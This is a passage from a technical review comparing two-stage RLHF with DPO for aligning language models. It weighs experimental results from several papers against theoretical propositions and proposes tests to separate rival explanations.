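| PPO, reward model the same size as the policy | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, more mathematics and code prompts | 62.4 | 58.9 |

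Shi and colleagues cite the Tülu results as a win for RLHF with a good reward model. But a reward model of the same size as the policy, trained on the same comparisons as DPO, accounts for 1.2 points of the 1.8-point gap. Better reward models also did not reliably produce better policies. When Ivison and colleagues trained the 13B reward model on a broader mix of data, its RewardBench score rose from 61.0 to 79.8, and it became better at picking the best of 16 answers from the starting model, but PPO's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

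The benchmarks also don't measure the quantity the theorems compare, which is regularized value under the reward that explains people's preferences. Averaged over the five datasets, PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and 2.3 on safety but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO-trained models were far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, which may explain some of their gains. A policy can improve on a mathematics benchmark without increasing its regularized value.

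A lead of 1 or 2 points is also small compared with the effects of other choices. With Llama 3, changing the prompts lowered PPO's average by 6.9 points and put it below DPO. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

### Where the comparison stands

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 still rely on these experiments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites both 2024 papers for the view that RLHF can beat DPO when PPO is well tuned. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the comparison "nuanced" and attributes the mixed results to data coverage, favoring DPO on diverse data and PPO where exploration matters. It also cites Ivison and colleagues as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good, but their results do not support this. On UltraFeedback, the best of their datasets, PPO led by 1.2 points,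 tied for the largest lead of the five.

In these comparisons, which used models with at most 34 billion parameters, well-tuned PPO usually has a modest lead on general tasks. It is unclear whether that lead holds for today's much larger models, because, as noted earlier, the ranking of training methods changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### The same loss for both methods

Swamy and colleagues tried to rule out PPO tuning as an explanation by using the DPO loss for both methods. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained one policy directly on human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from a starting policy, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. They call this online DPO, although they sampled only once rather than throughout training. It is a form of two-stage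 RLHF because the labels come from a reward model trained on the original comparisons.

GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage that it preferred, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2 | not reported |
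| Two-stage, from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Two-stage, from the DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The two-stage policies won with both models, although they were trained on the same human labels as the DPO policies and, in matched runs, for the same number of gradient steps. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also estimated the training objective itself and again found that the two-stage procedure improved on DPO, so the result does not depend only on GPT-4o's judgments.

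They then tested several explanations. In the earlier test of whether redundant samples help, nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the two-stage win rates by only 0.5 and 0.4 points. They also considered a difference in regularization unlikely, since both procedures used the same loss and penalty weight.

Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human dataset with pairs sampled from the starting model and labeled by GPT-4o. On these pairs, DPO scored 56.8, and the two-stage procedure scored 58.8 from the starting model and 65.2 from the DPO policy. They take the last figure as evidence against the explanation, because the gap persists on less varied data.

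But for policies trained from the same starting model, two-stage RLHF's lead over DPO shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. This roughly fits the earlier least-squares argument, which predicts that DPO comes close to RLHF when its preference pairs come from the reference policy. The labels also changed, with GPT-4o now both labeler and judge, so the smaller gap is only suggestive evidence for that explanation.

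The score of 65.2 has a possible explanation of its own. When the two-stage procedure begins from the DPO policy, that policy also becomes the new reference, so the penalty starts again from zero. If both rounds fitted the same reward r, the final policy would be proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(2r(x, y)/β),

which is what a single round would give with half the beta. A second round of ordinary DPO, with the first DPO policy as its reference, would show how much of the gain comes from restarting the penalty.

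The loss also differed slightly. In the revised version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues report that for the two-stage runs they multiplied the policy's logits by ten before computing probabilities, to match a sampling temperature of 0.1. They tested the policy at a temperature of 0.01, so the scaling meant it was trained in nearly the form in which it was tested. They spent a long time tuning offline DPO, which makes a badly chosen setting less likely, but the scaling could still have favored the two-stage runs.

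### Does a simple reward narrow the search?

Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that good answers are easier to recognize than to produce. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one. If a simple reward explains people's choices, the first stage should therefore learn it from few examples, even when the reward class also contains very complicated rewards. The second stage then returns a policy that is optimal for that reward. As a result, two-stage RLHF searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all the policies in its class.

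Their Theorem 3.1 formalizes part of this. For any subset of simple rewards whose optimal policies are all in the policy class, RLHF restricted to those rewards returns the same policies as maximum likelihood restricted to those optimal policies. This is the equivalence theorem applied to smaller classes. It does not prove that training a reward model finds simple rewards, or that training a DPO policy fails to find their optimal policies.

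The hypothesis offers a reason why two networks of the same size might learn differently from the same comparisons, which the equivalence theorem does not. In the dual-token task, an explicit L1 penalty favored simple rewards. The hypothesis is that ordinary neural network training favors them even without a penalty.

Some evidence suggests that the reward for summaries is simple. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. A 1.4B reward model did almost as well as a 6.9B one on summaries from a 6.9B policy, and a larger reward model gave no clear benefit to a 1.4B policy. Shi and colleagues infer from the same experiment that a policy has to be larger than a reward model to avoid misspecification. However, the experiment used policies that had not yet been trained on preferences, so it shows only that larger models write better summaries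 before that training.

### Making the policy simpler or the reward harder

If the hypothesis is right, the two-stage advantage should disappear when producing a good answer is no harder than recognizing one. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this situation in two ways, both with Pythia 1.4B.

They first shortened the task to two-word summaries, which require little planning. GPT-4o wrote and labeled the training pairs and wrote the reference summaries. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons against those references, and a further two-stage round raised this only to 23.2%. On full summaries, the win rate rose from 49.7% to 59.3%. The low starting point does not explain the difference, since the gains in log-odds are 0.07 for two-word summaries and 0.39 for full ones.

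For the other test, they kept the normal length but replaced the human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's words follow those of a reference summary. The models had no access to the reference summaries for the test posts. A reward model would have to predict them to score a new summary correctly, and a model that could predict them could also output them as its summaries. The DPO model scored 0.354 before a two-stage round and 0.352 after it.

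Both results are consistent with the hypothesis, but an inaccurate reward model would also make the second stage useless. That explanation is especially plausible for ROUGE-L, because the reward depends on text that the model cannot see, and it doesn't depend on how difficult the reward is relative to the policy. A stronger test would compare tasks where the reward models are equally accurate but good answers differ in how hard they are to produce.

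Shi and colleagues cite the ROUGE-L result as support for Proposition 4, in which online DPO cannot make up for a policy class that is too small. But a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score to 0.358, so the policy had not reached the limit of its class. The labels also came from a learned reward model, whereas in Proposition 4 online DPO uses labels based on the true reward.

The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the right policy directly. In the earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that summarization may need far more data than they had, but a gap that does not shrink is equally compatible with a difference in the model classes or in optimization.

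The same reward models fitted held-out human preferences better than DPO did. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the explicit reward scored 0.593 with the 1.4B model and DPO's implicit reward scored 0.526. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward and using a smaller beta raised its score to 0.567. With the 2.8B model, the explicit reward scored 0.610, and the same changes raised the implicit reward's score from 0.545 to 0.598. These changes closed more than half of the gap for both models, although the implicit reward kept its token-by-token form. If the gap existed only because a policy is harder to learn than a reward, it is not obvious why the changes would shrink it.

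### Rival explanations and how to test them

Each of these gaps has at least one explanation that does not involve the theorem cited for it:

| Observed gap | Theorem that would predict it | Rival explanation | Test that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO beats PPO on movie reviews | Proposition 5, if the reward class is too small | PPO did not reach the optimum, since it lost even with the true reward | Optimize the true reward with a more reliable method, then vary the size of the reward model |
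| PPO beats DPO on SafeRLHF (Xu and colleagues) | Proposition 3, if the policy class is too small | Filtering removed DPO's information about helpfulness | Train both methods on each version of the dataset |
| PPO beats DPO on programming (Xu and colleagues) | Proposition 3 | PPO received new test results throughout training | Give both methods the same number of tested programs, then vary how much of the policy is trainable |
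| PPO leads by about 1 point on general benchmarks (Ivison and colleagues) | Proposition 3, or Theorem 10 if the reward model favors sparse rewards | PPO encourages step-by-step reasoning, which the benchmarks reward | Score the policies on held-out preferences, with increasing numbers of comparisons |
| Two-stage training beats DPO on summaries (Swamy and colleagues) | Theorem 10, with the same condition | Different logit scaling, or DPO pairs from other policies | Use the same scaling and the same source of pairs for both |
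| The gap vanishes for two-word summaries and ROUGE-L (Swamy and colleagues) | None directly, though the simple-reward hypothesis predicts it | The reward model was inaccurate on these tasks | Compare tasks with equally accurate reward models |

The programming test is the most direct check of Proposition 3. If PPO led because the policy class was too small, its lead should grow as the researchers freeze more of the network, even with equal numbers of labels. If PPO led because of extra labels, equalizing the number of labels should remove most of the lead.

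### What the theorems cannot explain

Nobody has measured how much the function classes of a real reward model and policy differ. When both models start from the same network and learn from the same data, the theorems give no reason to expect either RLHF or DPO to do better unless we also assume something about which functions gradient descent finds first. The simple-reward hypothesis is one such assumption, and Razin and colleagues' account based on token cues is another.

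The theorems also describe the result of exact optimization, but real training stops earlier. DPO can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and its loss does not determine which other responses become more likely. The failure on CodeContests may be an extreme case of this. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code, although its starting model could solve some of the problems. How far probability shifts in this way depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, and the propositions about unlimited data include neither.

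A theorem about a fixed dataset also does not explain gains from additional data, such as the extra test results PPO used in the programming experiments. These gains can make two-stage RLHF the better choice in practice, but they do not show that it learns more from the same data.

RLHF and DPO can both favor responses that the fitted reward overrates, because both treat that reward as exact, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. If the classes match, the two fitted rewards overrate the same responses. The methods can still perform differently if one optimizes harder or stops later. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training kept improving scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval while lowering them on tests of mathematics and precise instruction following.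 The theorems do not predict when such declines begin, and Barla and colleagues warn that validation loss is not a reliable guide to when DPO should stop.

Protecting against such errors does not require a separate reward model either. Barla and colleagues train several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and favor responses that all of them rate highly. For finite sets of prompts and responses, they prove that the method works if the data cover the responses of the policy it is compared with. It also outperformed ordinary DPO in models of up to 34 billion parameters, though this result compares two versions of DPO rather than DPO with RLHF.

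Finally, the theorems do not predict the size of any gap. In Shi and colleagues' propositions, a strict inequality can mean a difference in regularized value of 4.7 (the example for Proposition 7) or 0.0000045 (the example for Proposition 9). The finite-sample bounds also depend on unknown constants and parameter counts. Even if regularized value could be predicted precisely, converting it into a win rate or benchmark score would require a model of how the judge or benchmark relates to the true reward. The theory is therefore equally compatible with a 1-point lead for Tülu 2 and a 6-point lead for Pythia.
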